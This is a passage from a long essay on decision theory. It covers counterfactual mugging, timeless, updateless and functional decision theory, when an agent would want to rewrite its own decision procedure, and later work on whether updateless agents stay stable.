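The agent saw heads on Monday. Whether it would have paid after tails depends on the program it would have written on Tuesday if it had seen tails. The agent treats that decision as fixed because it has a different input. It concludes that paying would cost $100 and gain it nothing, so it writes a program that refuses. It would have reasoned the same way after tails, so the snapshot agent gets nothing however the coin landed, while a full UDT agent is certain to get $9,900. As in the original two-sided problem, a timeless agent might avoid this outcome through symmetry,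 here by treating its two possible decisions on Tuesday as the output of a single computation.

Meacham discusses a case that bears on whether a snapshot agent is making a mistake about Monday's coin. An evidential agent starts life already knowing what is in both of Newcomb's boxes. Even if it can bind itself, it will take both boxes and end up with $1,000. Meacham doesn't count this against the agent's theory, because the agent never expected that taking one box would make it rich. Similarly, a snapshot agent written on Tuesday has always known that the coin landed heads, so it has never expected to gain by paying. The timeless agent that wrote it did expect to gain by paying, but only until Monday.

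If the agent did want full UDT, it would have to recover beliefs that it no longer holds. A second version of Meacham's cohesive theory suggests how. It scores a policy S by

CoEU₂(S) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) · Σ icᵢ(w : S) · u(w),

where icᵢ is one set of probabilities the agent might have started with, cr(icᵢ) is its present probability that it did start with them, and u(w) is the value it now puts on world w. The second sum runs over possible worlds. An agent that is sure it once gave Monday's coin even odds will pay in the one-sided mugging.

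Meacham prefers to start from the probabilities an agent ought to have without any evidence. He notes that some philosophers think these are the same for every agent, while others think they can differ. If they can differ, a timeless agent that wanted to become a full UDT agent would still have to decide which one to become.

### When the agent would leave its code alone

A timeless agent has little reason to rewrite itself if it thinks it is unlikely ever to meet a predictor of this kind. Suppose it sees a one-in-a-million chance of ever taking part in Yudkowsky's version of the mugging. A rewrite that makes it pay is then worth 0.000001 × $499,500, or about 50 cents. If the computing time for the rewrite costs more than that, the agent won't make the change. The risk of a bug could also outweigh the benefit. A one-in-a-billion chance of an error that costs $1 billion is an expected loss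 of $1, twice what the rewrite is worth.

The agent should make this comparison for all such problems together, because one rewrite as a snapshot agent covers them all. A thousand problems, each with a one-in-a-million chance and similar stakes, would justify paying about $500 for the rewrite.

The odds within each problem matter too. One participant pointed out under *Two Types of Updatelessness* that some counterfactual muggings are bad deals. You wouldn't want to hand over $10 for the sake of $1,000,000 in a world you had always considered very unlikely, even if the predictor considered it likely. If t is the probability you assigned to that world in advance, a policy of paying has an expected value of 1,000,000t − 10(1 − t) dollars, which is positive only if t is above about 1 in 100,000. A snapshot agent uses the value of t it had when it was written, and refuses to pay if that value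 is below the threshold.

The agent may also expect to meet predictors that punish payers. Suppose a punisher tosses a fair coin and does nothing on heads. On tails, it takes $1,000,000 from anyone who would pay in an ordinary counterfactual mugging. The agent can't escape by paying only ordinary muggers, because that is exactly what the punisher punishes. If r is the probability of meeting an ordinary mugger and k is the probability of meeting a punisher, becoming a payer is worth

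499,500r − 500,000k.

This is zero when k is 0.999 times r, so the agent breaks even if there are 999 punishers for every 1,000 ordinary muggers. If the punishers take the money without tossing a coin, it breaks even at about one punisher for every two ordinary muggers. When punishers are more common than the break-even ratio, the agent would rather be a refuser even before it has seen a coin. TDT already makes it refuse after heads, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

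An agent can also have external reasons to rewrite itself, unrelated to any conflict in its decision theory. The same participant imagined a predictor that threatens everything you hold dear unless you edit yourself into some agent X. You would probably do it, unless X would be a worse threat than the predictor. The participant concluded that wanting to edit yourself isn't always a reflective inconsistency, and that an AI should modify itself under certain external incentives. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the predictor doesn't care which program the agent runs, as long as the agent would pay.

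## Whether wanting to be rewritten is a fault: the dispute after functional decision theory, 2017 to 2021

In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky had already granted that a rational agent may sometimes want a different decision algorithm. His example is the Alphabetical Box. A superintelligence offers you box A, which holds $1,000, and box B, which holds $2,000. It will kill your daughter unless you choose by picking whichever box comes first in the alphabet. The superintelligence reads your thoughts, so taking box A because you have worked out that this would save her doesn't count.

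A human might not be able to do anything about this threat, but an AI with access to its own source code could add an exception that covers one hour of one morning and tells it to pick the alphabetically first box without considering the consequences. Any agent that maximizes expected utility and cares enough about its daughter would make this change, whichever decision theory it follows. So all such agents are reflectively inconsistent in this problem. Yudkowsky didn't count this against any of them, and he would have thought less of an algorithm that refused to rewrite itself under such a threat.

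An agent can also avoid reflective inconsistency simply by valuing its own way of thinking above anything a predictor could offer. It will then never want to change, however badly it does. Yudkowsky called this kind of consistency trivial.

### Payoffs that depend only on decisions

Yudkowsky thought an agent's wish to rewrite itself should count against its decision theory only when the wish arises in a fair problem. He proposed that in a fair problem, which he called "decision-determined", the payoff may depend on what you decide, but not on how you decide it or on anything else about you. Newcomb's problem qualifies if the predictor responds only to which boxes you will take. Nozick's original version doesn't quite qualify, because his predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a coin.

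Even if everyone who made the same choice has so far had the same result, the payoff may depend on more than the choice. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. By coincidence, only people with a certain gene have ever taken B, and it would make anyone without the gene ill for just a day. The payoff depends on the gene as well as the choice, so the records alone don't show that B is a bad choice for everyone.

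Defenders of CDT have an answer to the charge that causal agents end up poor in Newcomb's problem. The philosopher James Joyce imagined Rachel, a causal agent who takes the extra $1,000, and her rich friend Irene, who refused it. Rachel admits that she would like to be Irene's type. But she says she is wishing for Irene's options, and that taking the $1,000 was right given her own. Yudkowsky replied that Rachel only wishes she were someone who takes one box, whatever gene or algorithm leads her to do it. But he did not call her irrational. He said he had shown that causal agents are reflectively inconsistent on a class of problems, including some from real life, and he left readers to decide how much that mattered.

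Counterfactual mugging falls outside Yudkowsky's class of problems. He allowed the payoff to depend only on decisions that the agent "does definitely face" at some point. If the coin lands tails, nobody asks the agent for $1,000, but it gets the million only if it would have paid when asked. Under the strict terms of the 2010 paper, then, TDT's refusal to pay doesn't count against it.

But the paper, taken literally, is too narrow for Yudkowsky's own purposes. His best argument that predictions are a fair basis for rewards was Parfit's hitchhiker. The driver would have to spend $20 on food and gas to rescue you, and he wants $100 in return. He avoids passengers who won't pay, but he isn't trying to punish rational people. Yet a hitchhiker who wouldn't pay never reaches the city, so he never faces the decision that the rescue depends on. Yudkowsky did say that the hitchhiker problem isn't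 purely decision-determined, but his reason was that real drivers also react to things like blushing.

The class must therefore expand to include at least the decisions an agent would face if it were going to make them in the way that earns the reward. Counterfactual mugging requires a further expansion, because even an agent willing to pay may not face the decision, depending on how the coin lands. This second expansion allows the payoff to depend on the agent's whole policy.

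| Problem | What the payoff depends on | How a timeless agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical Box | How you reach your decision | Rewrites itself, as any expected-utility maximizer would |
| Newcomb's problem, closed boxes | A decision that everyone faces | Does best |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | A decision that only people who would pay ever face | Does best if it recomputes what it has observed |
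| Counterfactual mugging | A decision that a coin can keep anyone from facing | Refuses, and expects $499,500 less than a payer before the toss |

There is a good reason to take the further step. The Alphabetical Box is unfair because it rewards a method of choosing, whereas the predictor in counterfactual mugging treats everyone who would hand over the money alike, whether they got there by calculation, habit or alphabetical order. Yudkowsky had taken this step by the time he wrote about FDT. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) quotes a draft in which a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior" in it. Counterfactual mugging meets that condition, so TDT fails the test Yudkowsky adopted later, though it passes the one he set in 2010.

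Schwarz objected that the later test is not neutral. A causal theorist can reply that Newcomb's problem isn't fair either, because the outcome depends on what is in the closed box, which the agent can't control. The wider class also includes problems that nobody had in mind. If you might meet either an ordinary mugger or someone who punishes people who pay, your payoff still depends only on your policy, yet no policy does best against both.

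### FDT drops the update

In March 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky was a senior researcher, announced a paper on functional decision theory by Nate Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein. MIRI's *New paper* presents FDT as a generalization of UDT and as the successor to TDT. It also contains the remark, which Rice later quoted, that TDT "made the mistake of conditioning on observations". Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, developed the theory at greater length. In the notation used earlier for TDT, its formula is

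FDT(s) = argmax(a ∈ A) Σᵢ U(Oᵢ) · P(Oᵢ | do(FDT(s) = a)),

where do( … ) stands for an intervention that sets the output of the decision function. As in UDT, the formula doesn't condition on s, so an FDT agent pays in counterfactual mugging. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that such agents have no need for binding precommitments, because they can "simply adopt the optimal predisposition on the fly".

FDT is less clearly separate from TDT than the formula suggests. MIRI described FDT as an umbrella term with fewer philosophical commitments than UDT, and listed updatelessness among the further views that its researchers tended to hold. In August 2021 Rob Bensinger posted *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between MIRI researchers and staff of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy asked for a case in which FDT and an updateless version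 of EDT disagree. Abram Demski of MIRI replied that FDT may or may not be updateless, and that FDT with updating is basically TDT. But in his notes at the top of the post, Bensinger wrote that FDT and UDT superseded TDT because an agent following TDT refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

The name "FDT" therefore covers one theory that recommends paying in counterfactual mugging and another that doesn't. The objections that follow are to FDT as the 2017 formula defines it. Some of them don't apply to TDT, so a defender of TDT can use those against FDT. Others apply to both theories.

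### A good disposition and a bad act

Schwarz had refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the editors rejected it, and he then published his objections. He starts from a common view among decision theorists, that in some situations you would be better off being irrational. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public. A blackmailer who predicts people's reactions extremely well demands $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. FDT tells you to refuse, because blackmailers mostly leave people alone if they would refuse. Schwarz finds this advice insane, because you are already facing the demand and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Being disposed to refuse may have been good, but for Schwarz that doesn't make the refusal rational.

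Schwarz also questioned the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who have received the demand, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse are ruined. Over whole lifetimes the refusers may come out ahead, because they receive fewer demands. Schwarz preferred to judge a theory by how well it does across a wide range of problems, regardless of how they arose. He admitted that he couldn't prove his test was better.

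A LessWrong user, dxu, replied that the person who receives the demand may not be real. If you would refuse, dxu argued, the blackmailer has almost certainly foreseen this and sent no demand, so you are probably a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

You can accept dxu's argument about blackmail and still refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. A policy of refusing blackmail makes blackmail unlikely, but a policy of paying the mugger doesn't affect the coin flip, and half of all payers end up handing over $1,000.

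Yudkowsky had answered a similar objection in 2010, from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had called it absurd to leave $1,000 in a transparent box. He replied that if you reject a new theory whenever its choices look absurd under your present theory, you can never change theories. He imagined an agent called Abby, whose bug makes her pick the alphabetically first option whenever there are exactly four. If her four options include an eight percent chance of $100 and a ninety percent chance of $10,000, she takes the eight percent chance, and any other choice feels absurd to her. She can still notice that agents without the bug end up richer, and repair herself.

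The comparison with Abby works better against CDT than against TDT. When Abby chooses, she could have an expected $9,000 instead of $8 by choosing differently. A timeless agent that has seen heads has no better option than refusing to pay, because paying would leave it $1,000 poorer.

Schwarz proposed that an agent could also get the benefits of a firm disposition by changing what it cares about. An agent with a strong sense of pride will refuse blackmail while following ordinary causal decision theory, because it would rather be ruined than give in. A timeless agent could prepare for counterfactual mugging in much the same way. If it gives itself a sense of honor before the toss, so that refusing would feel worse than losing $1,000, it will pay after heads without departing from TDT. Like the other forms of binding, this has to happen before the agent learns how the coin landed.

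### A bomb in plain view

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, proposed Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that if you are certain what each of your options would bring, you should choose the one that brings the most. His counterexample to FDT has two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and taking Left will burn you to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right, and she left a note saying that she had predicted this. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever respond to your choice, yet FDT recommends taking Left.

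Wei Dai noticed an ambiguity in the story. If the predictor simulated you in front of an empty Left box, the simulation would have taken Left, so a real bomb there would mean that the predictor had made an error, and even UDT would take Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* removes the ambiguity by specifying that the predictor predicted what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left.

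Stated that way, the case shows why FDT takes Left. Someone who would take Right on seeing a bomb almost always finds one and pays $100. Someone who would take Left almost always finds the box empty and pays nothing, but has a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death. In advance, it is better to be someone who would take Left, unless you would pay more than $10²⁶ to avoid that death.

Demski, commenting under MacAskill's post, compared the objection to the complaint of a gambler who has just lost a trillion-trillion-to-one bet and now calls the bet irrational. He thought anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind how agents come to face it. That account supplies the prior probabilities, and one should judge a theory by how well its policy does on average over them. In MacAskill's case, we know from the failure rate that other outcomes were possible. If we were told only that Left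 kills you and Right costs $100, an updateless agent would take Right like anyone else.

MacAskill had heard a version of this reply before he published, and his post answers it with an example about sandwiches. Suppose your prior was that you prefer avocado, but you have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. If you judge by the prior, it seems you should eat the avocado. Demski answered that you use the prior to rank policies, and a policy can respond to what you learn. Suppose the prior gave a 70% chance that you prefer avocado, and that the sandwich you prefer is worth 1 unit to you and the other is worth nothing. Always eating avocado is then worth 0.7, while tasting both and eating the one you prefer is worth 1. So the better policy, judged by the prior, is one on which you eat hummus if you turn out to like it better. Dai's agent with the urn learned from what it saw in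 the same way.

The sandwich is therefore no problem for Demski's standard, but the bomb still is. MacAskill thought we can keep Guaranteed Payoffs and say everything sensible about dispositions, as long as we evaluate acts and dispositions separately. A causal theorist can hold that taking Right is the right act, and that someone who would take Left is the right sort of person to be. Similarly, a utilitarian can think that people do more good if they almost never calculate. On this view, FDT's defenders mistake an account of which decision procedure to have for an account of which act is right.

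Demski replied that the argument still holds when these distinctions are drawn carefully. CDT and EDT each do best by their own standard, but agents using either would often choose FDT for later problems if they could, whereas an FDT agent would keep FDT. TDT also does best by its own standard, and a timeless agent would often replace it too, but with a snapshot agent, which keeps what it already knows.

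A timeless agent obeys Guaranteed Payoffs when it refuses the mugger, which gives defenders of TDT a reason to side with MacAskill, but whether it obeys the principle in front of the bomb depends on how we read the theory. If the agent holds its observation fixed, it takes Right. If it recomputes whatever lies downstream of its decision, it recomputes the bomb too. Suppose that before looking, it thought it was equally likely to take Left or Right on seeing a bomb. Then seeing the bomb doesn't change the chance of a prediction error, which stays at one in a trillion trillion. The agent concludes that if its output were "Left", the box would almost certainly have been empty, so it takes Left. It does this even though it updates, so restoring the update isn't enough to satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs.

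### Becoming almost anything

In a 2021 essay, Carlsmith objected to any argument from self-modification on the grounds that, in the right circumstances, it can be rational to turn yourself into almost anything. If a predictor will pay you millions to believe that Paris is in Ohio, it may be worth rewriting yourself to believe it, but the belief would still be false. Similarly, an agent's willingness to pay to become a one-boxer, or a payer, doesn't show that one-boxing or paying is right. He thought that someone who uses such arguments has to say more, perhaps by restricting them to fair problems or to changes that are beneficial in many different circumstances.

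Like the Alphabetical Box, Carlsmith's Paris case rewards a state of mind, so Yudkowsky's restriction to fair problems excludes it. The restriction excludes counterfactual mugging only if we keep the clause about decisions that the agent definitely faces, and that clause also excluded the hitchhiker. The restriction therefore rules out Carlsmith's example, but it doesn't show that wanting to become a payer is a reason to pay.

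Carlsmith said that he would happily pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, and he asked why anyone would strap on a bomb to force themselves to pay when they could learn to keep commitments. He also suspected that much of the dispute was about words. Both sides agree that it is better to be someone who pays, and that you should bind yourself if you can. They disagree about whether to call the payment a rational act or an irrational act that follows from a rational disposition.

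The dispute can fairly be called verbal when the agent has had a chance to bind itself, because both sides then hand over the money. When the counterfactual mugging comes without warning, as in Nesov's version, one side pays $1,000 and the other keeps it, so they disagree about what to do.

Carlsmith also worried about theories on which you should follow the policy you would have committed to. These theories have to specify what you are assumed to know when you choose the policy. Your actual past beliefs may be a poor choice, since you might have grown up in a religion you now reject. An agent that updates doesn't have this problem, because it uses the beliefs it has now.

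### Demski's answer to Leong

Chris Leong, one of the inventors of the two-sided mugging, asked on LessWrong why anyone should pay in the original problem. He accepted that you should commit to paying in future muggings. But in this one you made no commitment, and you now know you lost the coin flip. He wanted a reason to act as if you had committed.

Demski answered that the purpose of decision theory is to work out in advance how to choose. While we are thinking about counterfactual mugging in general, the coin has not been flipped, and paying is the better policy. A way of reasoning that would later make us refuse is worse by our current standards, so we should adopt one that makes us pay. Someone who has adopted it won't reconsider when the predictor appears, because paying will then seem right to them.

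Leong thought this was circular, because the reason for counting the tails result is that payers do better on average, and that average already includes the tails result. Demski replied that the refuser's reasoning is circular too. If we use a theory to judge its own recommendations once we are in the situation, every theory will approve of itself.

Leong then proposed a case with higher stakes, in which the predictor wants to cut off your hand and would have saved your life if the coin had landed the other way. Demski thought this could still be a good deal, since your life could just as easily have been at risk. But he conceded that a single refusal isn't clearly irrational, because an agent has to learn how to reason and may refuse a few muggings before it learns to pay. He thought it would be wrong to go on refusing forever. Leong replied that he was asking about an agent that is mugged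 only once, and that for such an agent this sounded a lot like permission to refuse.

Demski's argument is convincing for anyone who considers the problem before the coin lands, and a timeless agent at that point agrees with him. It is much weaker for an agent that learns of the game and the result at the same time. That agent never had the earlier standpoint from which paying looked better, and Demski needs a reason for it to adopt that standpoint now.

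Leong came to favor updateless reasoning, but for a different reason. In the two-sided mugging, someone who refuses to pay does worse however the coin lands. Leong preferred this argument because it doesn't depend on that person caring about a result that didn't happen.

### Update, refuse, and bind beforehand

A defender of TDT can say that an agent should update on everything it learns, refuse to pay once it knows the coin has landed heads, and bind itself beforehand whenever it can. This advice is consistent because the agent has different information before and after it sees the coin.

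The defender can also point to a difference between the refuser and Rachel. Rachel walks away with $1,000 but still wishes she were Irene's type. After heads, the refuser does not envy payers, who are $1,000 worse off. A refuser who sees tails does have something to regret, since a payer in the same position has just received a million dollars.

Dai came close to accepting this defense for one kind of agent. Suppose you care only about yourself, not your copies, and the simulation in the bomb story also saw a bomb. You might be the simulation, in which case your choice makes no difference to you. If you are real, taking Left will burn you, so you take Right. UDT can't represent values like these, because its utility function covers whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is you. Another commenter under MacAskill's post objected that, before opening their eyes, such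 a person would still have wanted to bind themselves to take Left. Dai agreed, but said the person could answer that they hadn't bound themselves, and that given their values it was now rational to take Right. He wasn't sure how to reply to that unless someone could show that the values were wrong.

If wanting to be rewritten isn't a fault in a timeless agent, it is hard to see why it should be one in a causal agent. A causal theorist can give parallel advice about Newcomb's problem, recommending that people take both boxes but bind themselves beforehand whenever they can. Anyone who defends TDT this way therefore needs a different argument for taking one box.

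Near the end of the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky compared the theories by the accuracy of their forecasts. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem never errs, and that the million was there in 63 of the last 100 games. A causal agent using this record values taking one box at $630,000 and taking both at $631,000. It would actually get $1,000,000 from one box and $1,000 from both. It would also welcome a third option, taking both boxes and betting $100 that the million is there, with a return of $500 if it is. It values the bet at 0.63 × 500 − 100 = $215, but everyone who chooses this option loses the $100. A timeless agent correctly predicts the result of each option.

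Yudkowsky used this argument against CDT, but it also supports keeping the update. After heads, a timeless agent correctly predicts that it will lose $1,000 if it pays and nothing if it refuses. An updateless agent pays because of an expected gain of $499,500, but that figure is not a forecast of anything that can still happen to it.

The argument from forecasts works only if the agent holds its observations fixed. An agent that recomputes them may see the million in a transparent box and calculate that taking both boxes would be worth only about $1,000, even though anyone who took both at that point would leave with $1,001,000. A defender therefore has to choose between two kinds of agent. An agent that holds its observations fixed makes accurate forecasts and takes Right in the bomb problem, but it won't pay the driver once it reaches the city, so it has to bind itself in advance even for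 Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent that recomputes its observations pays the driver without binding itself, but it may also take the box with the bomb. It refuses the mugger only because the coin doesn't depend on its decision.

Leong's two-sided mugging is a problem for both positions, because an agent that refuses can't say that refusing made it richer. Unless the agent can appeal to the symmetry between heads and tails, it has to bind itself in advance, and it can't do that if it first hears about the game after the toss.

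## Whether updateless agents are themselves stable: work from 2018 to 2026

A timeless agent that expects counterfactual muggings would turn itself into a snapshot agent, which follows the policy that looked best on its beliefs at the time of the rewrite. Whether it would then rewrite itself again depends on whether its properties "tile", a term that Demski and colleagues define through trust. They treat an agent as a series of moments, each making one decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if it would not prefer to modify it, even if it could. A set of properties tiles if earlier moments trust later ones, so that the properties persist over time. CDT doesn't tile, because a causal agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem would rather be a different kind of agent.

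In August 2024, Demski wrote in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* that he knew of no tiling theorem for UDT, so its stability was only a conjecture. By March 2025, he, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport had sketched several such theorems.

### A short proof for agents that choose whole policies

The simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1, which chooses

π* = argmax(π ∈ Π) E_p(u | π* = π).

Here Π is the set of policies, u is the agent's utility, and E_p is the expected value under the prior p. On the right, "π* = π" is the agent's supposition that it follows π. Some policies include acts of self-modification, such as a robot rewiring itself with a soldering iron. Each of these acts has an imitation, in which the robot only pretends to use the iron and nobody outside can tell. One can therefore convert any policy that includes a rewrite into one that doesn't by replacing the rewrite with its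 imitation and putting the behavior the rewrite would have caused directly into the policy.

The proof assumes Policy Fairness, meaning that two policies with the same outward behavior have the same expected utility. A policy that includes a rewrite therefore does only as well as one that acts the same way but leaves the code alone, so it can't beat every policy without a rewrite. In counterfactual mugging, "rewrite myself before the toss, then pay" and "pretend to rewrite myself, then pay" are both worth $499,500. Policy Fairness excludes problems like the Alphabetical Box, where the payoff depends on how the agent thinks. The theorem also allows the agent to be indifferent between rewriting itself and not.

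The proof works for any prior. A snapshot agent is a UDT 1.1 agent whose prior is the set of beliefs it held when it was written, so in fair problems it has no reason to rewrite itself again. But an agent with an absurd prior is just as stable. Requiring stability therefore counts against TDT without favoring any particular prior for its replacement.

### Gains for you and gains for someone you might have been

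Demski had been cautious about the argument from consistency since 2018, when he distinguished two kinds of problem in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. His example of the kind he called all-upside is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can reason about it. The agent can simulate the predictor and learn its prediction. If the agent then treats the prediction as fixed, it takes both boxes, since that is worth $1,000 more whatever the prediction was. The predictor can work out that such an agent will take both, so it leaves the $1 million box empty. An agent that decides to take only that box before running the simulation, and ignores the result, gets the million.

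His example of the mixed-upside kind is counterfactual mugging, where the gain goes to a possible self that the agent no longer believes in. Whether the deal is good depends on the prior. With Yudkowsky's amounts, paying is the better policy only if the prior chance of tails is above 1 in 1,001. Agent Simulates Predictor involves no such trade-off, because the agent that ignores the prediction ends up richer.

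The commenter who thought that reflective consistency forces full updatelessness also argued that reflectively inconsistent theories weren't worth studying, since an AI would soon abandon them. Demski agreed only in part. He wanted all-upside updatelessness, but thought the mixed-upside kind "falls apart" once an agent is uncertain about mathematics as well as coin flips. He suggested that a good theory might be reflectively consistent without being fully updateless, or that we might have to give up reflective consistency and find another way to get whatever we wanted from it.

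### A digit of pi instead of a coin

The difficulty with mathematics goes back to September 2009, when Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaced the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. The predictor tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have given you $10,000, provided that you would have paid on an even digit.

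Before you know the digit, even and odd seem equally likely, so the conflict is the same as with the coin, except that calculating the digit is enough to make paying look like a pure loss, even if you observe nothing. Dai's original algorithm ignores its input when it weighs the world-programs, but its "mathematical intuition" subroutine may be good enough to calculate the digit. If so, the subroutine gives the odd case no weight and the agent refuses to pay. Before running the calculation, it would have paid up to $4,950 to bind itself. So an agent that never updates on its observations can still have the timeless agent's problem if it updates on its own calculations.

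*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) illustrates the conflict with a weak agent that has to write a more powerful one. The weak agent can't calculate the digit, so it wants its successor to pay even if the successor finds the digit obvious. The suggested remedy is a "logical prior", which the powerful agent inherits from its creators and keeps using for muggings. It would still calculate the digit for an ordinary bet.

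It is less clear what the predictor should calculate when the digit is odd. It has to work out whether you would pay if the digit were even, but a correct calculation of the digit will always give an odd one. Nesov proposed that the predictor find the step in your program that checks whether the digit is odd, replace its result with "no", and run the rest. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* argues that the question has no answer if you check the digit yourself, because you would find that it is odd. If you don't check, the predictor can consider what you would do if you were told that it is even.

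In the discussion under Nesov's post, someone asked whether you should also pay if the predictor's claim were about the number 0. Nesov thought that your knowledge of a distant digit comes from one procedure in your mind, so surgery can alter it cleanly. Making 1 an even number, however, would disturb almost everything you know. Dai concluded that the result of the surgery depends on how someone happened to program the predictor. An agent that knew the predictor's code, and expected a large enough reward, would edit its own code until the surgery gave the profitable answer. If we count these problems, he wrote, "then no decision algorithm is reflectively consistent". He exempted the version in which the predictor considers what you would do if told the digit, because that question has a definite answer.

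### Which state of ignorance to start from

Even with a well-defined problem, the agent needs a prior over mathematical facts. For a coin toss it can use the odds from before the toss, but its knowledge of mathematics grows in many stages, so it must choose which stage to use. Demski asked how many shortcuts for recognizing primes an agent should use before it decides whether a mugging based on a large number is a good deal.

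Suppose the predictor picks a hundred-digit number. If the number isn't prime, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is prime, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid. Paying is the better policy if the chance of a prime is above 1 in 101. About 1 in 230 hundred-digit numbers is prime, and each fact the agent works out changes the odds.

| What the agent has worked out | Chance that the number is prime | Better policy |
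|---|---|---|
| It has a hundred digits | 0.44% | Refuse |
| It is odd | 0.87% | Refuse |
| It isn't a multiple of 3 either | 1.3% | Pay |
| A full test shows that it isn't prime | 0% | Refuse |

None of these rows is obviously the right prior. The last can't be the prior if the agent is to be updateless about the number at all, but even the first three conflict with one another.

One participant in the 2018 discussion tried to avoid probabilities. In his model, the agent searches short proofs, the predictor searches longer ones, and the mathematical fact takes an even longer proof to settle. The agent pays, but only because it can't prove what would happen if it refused. An agent too weak to settle the fact also can't prove that the fact is hard to settle, so it can't rule out that the predictor knows the fact and would reward everyone. Demski replied that an agent could estimate the difficulty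 from experience or from what cryptographers believe. The participant then proposed that the agent spend a short, fixed time choosing a successor program and run that program from then on.

Demski worried that a policy chosen so early could be terrible. He had in mind logical induction, a method by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. These probabilities become reliable as the computation runs, but early on they can be almost anything. The agent therefore relies on arbitrary numbers if it chooses its policy too soon, but if it waits too long, it already knows the answer and refuses.

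### When a snapshot agent should have kept learning

Committing early can also be costly when the agent is uncertain only about ordinary facts. Suppose a timeless agent rewrites itself on Tuesday. On Friday it will meet either an ordinary mugger or a punisher, who tosses a coin and on tails takes $1,000,000 from anyone who would pay an ordinary mugger. The agent is 80% sure that it lives in a safe town, where 90% of these predictors are muggers and 10% are punishers. Otherwise it lives in a dangerous town, where the proportions are reversed. Being a payer is worth

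safe town: 0.9 × 499,500 − 0.1 × 500,000 = $399,550

dangerous town: 0.1 × 499,500 − 0.9 × 500,000 = −$400,050

Given the agent's beliefs on Tuesday, paying has an expected value of 0.8 × 399,550 − 0.2 × 400,050 = $239,630, so the agent writes a program that always pays. On Thursday it reads a reliable report that the town is dangerous. If the program still pays, its expected loss is $400,050. An agent that had kept TDT would refuse to pay and lose nothing.

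The agent could have foreseen this on Tuesday. A program that pays unless it reads that the town is dangerous is worth 0.8 × 399,550 = $319,640, which is $80,010 more. The best policy on Tuesday's beliefs therefore includes the exception, and a snapshot agent that follows the best policy will refuse to pay. The exception is worth having even if the agent thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the town is dangerous. But it then adds only 40 cents to the program's value, and an agent with limited computing power might not bother to work it out.

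If the agent has never thought of punishers, it has no reason to include the exception. A comment under Demski's 2024 post describes an earlier version of open-minded updatelessness that would help, in which an agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities or changes its mind about how to set priors.

The calculation also assumes that the predictors consider what the agent would do after reading the report it actually read. Demski and colleagues show why this matters with a mugging in which a predictor asks you for $10 if a coin lands heads, and gives you $100 on tails if you would have paid. Every bias of the coin is equally likely, and you see some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what you would do after those tosses, you should refuse when the chance of heads is above 10/11. After ten heads in ten practice tosses the chance is 11/12, so you refuse.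 But if the predictor considers how likely you are to pay across all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should pay even after ten heads. An updateless agent therefore uses the evidence from the practice tosses only in the first case.

### Worlds that never stop mattering

In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski gives an example in which no exception helps. An agent's prior gives equal chances to Earth and to Lizard World, where lizards reward agents whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. The agent then lives on Earth for decades and sees no lizards. If a policy of paying the mugger on Earth is worth $499,500 in advance and the lizards' reward is larger, an agent that follows UDT will still refuse to pay. The policy "refuse only if I see lizards" earns no reward, because the lizards care about what the agent does on Earth. The problem remains at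 a smaller prior probability of Lizard World if the reward is large enough. At 1 in 1,000, the reward would have to be about $499 million.

Dai replied that ordinary Bayesian agents face a similar problem. An agent might start out confident that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples, and it may see nothing in life that changes its mind. He thought reasonable priors would deal with both cases. Demski answered that an agent that updates has more ways to recover, because evidence or feedback can lower the weight it gives to the god, whereas a UDT agent keeps using the original weight it gave to Lizard World. Dai is right that a good enough prior solves the problem, but an updateless agent depends much more heavily on having one. A snapshot agent written after decades on Earth is in a better position than a full UDT agent, because its prior already includes the evidence against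 lizards.

Demski's other example is a predictor that returns every week to ask for $100 because of the same coin flip. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have brought $10,000 every week to anyone who would have paid. If every dollar counts equally, UDT recommends paying forever, since the odds and amounts are the same each week. Demski expected many readers to feel foolish about still paying by the hundredth week, and more so if the predictor used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

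He considered a principle called Eventual Learning to prevent this. At each time, the agent applies UDT using the beliefs it would have had at an earlier time, which keeps moving forward. The agent eventually takes any given fact into account, so it eventually stops paying. Demski didn't endorse the principle outright, and he attributed the main objection to an imaginary critic: an agent that will one day update on the coin can foresee this and has a reason to rewrite itself so that it won't. Eventual Learning therefore brings back a milder form of the conflict in TDT.

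You could also treat the two results of the toss as parties to a bargain. Suppose the predictor will come five times and you start with $500. You would maximize the product of your final wealth in the two cases instead of adding up your expected winnings.

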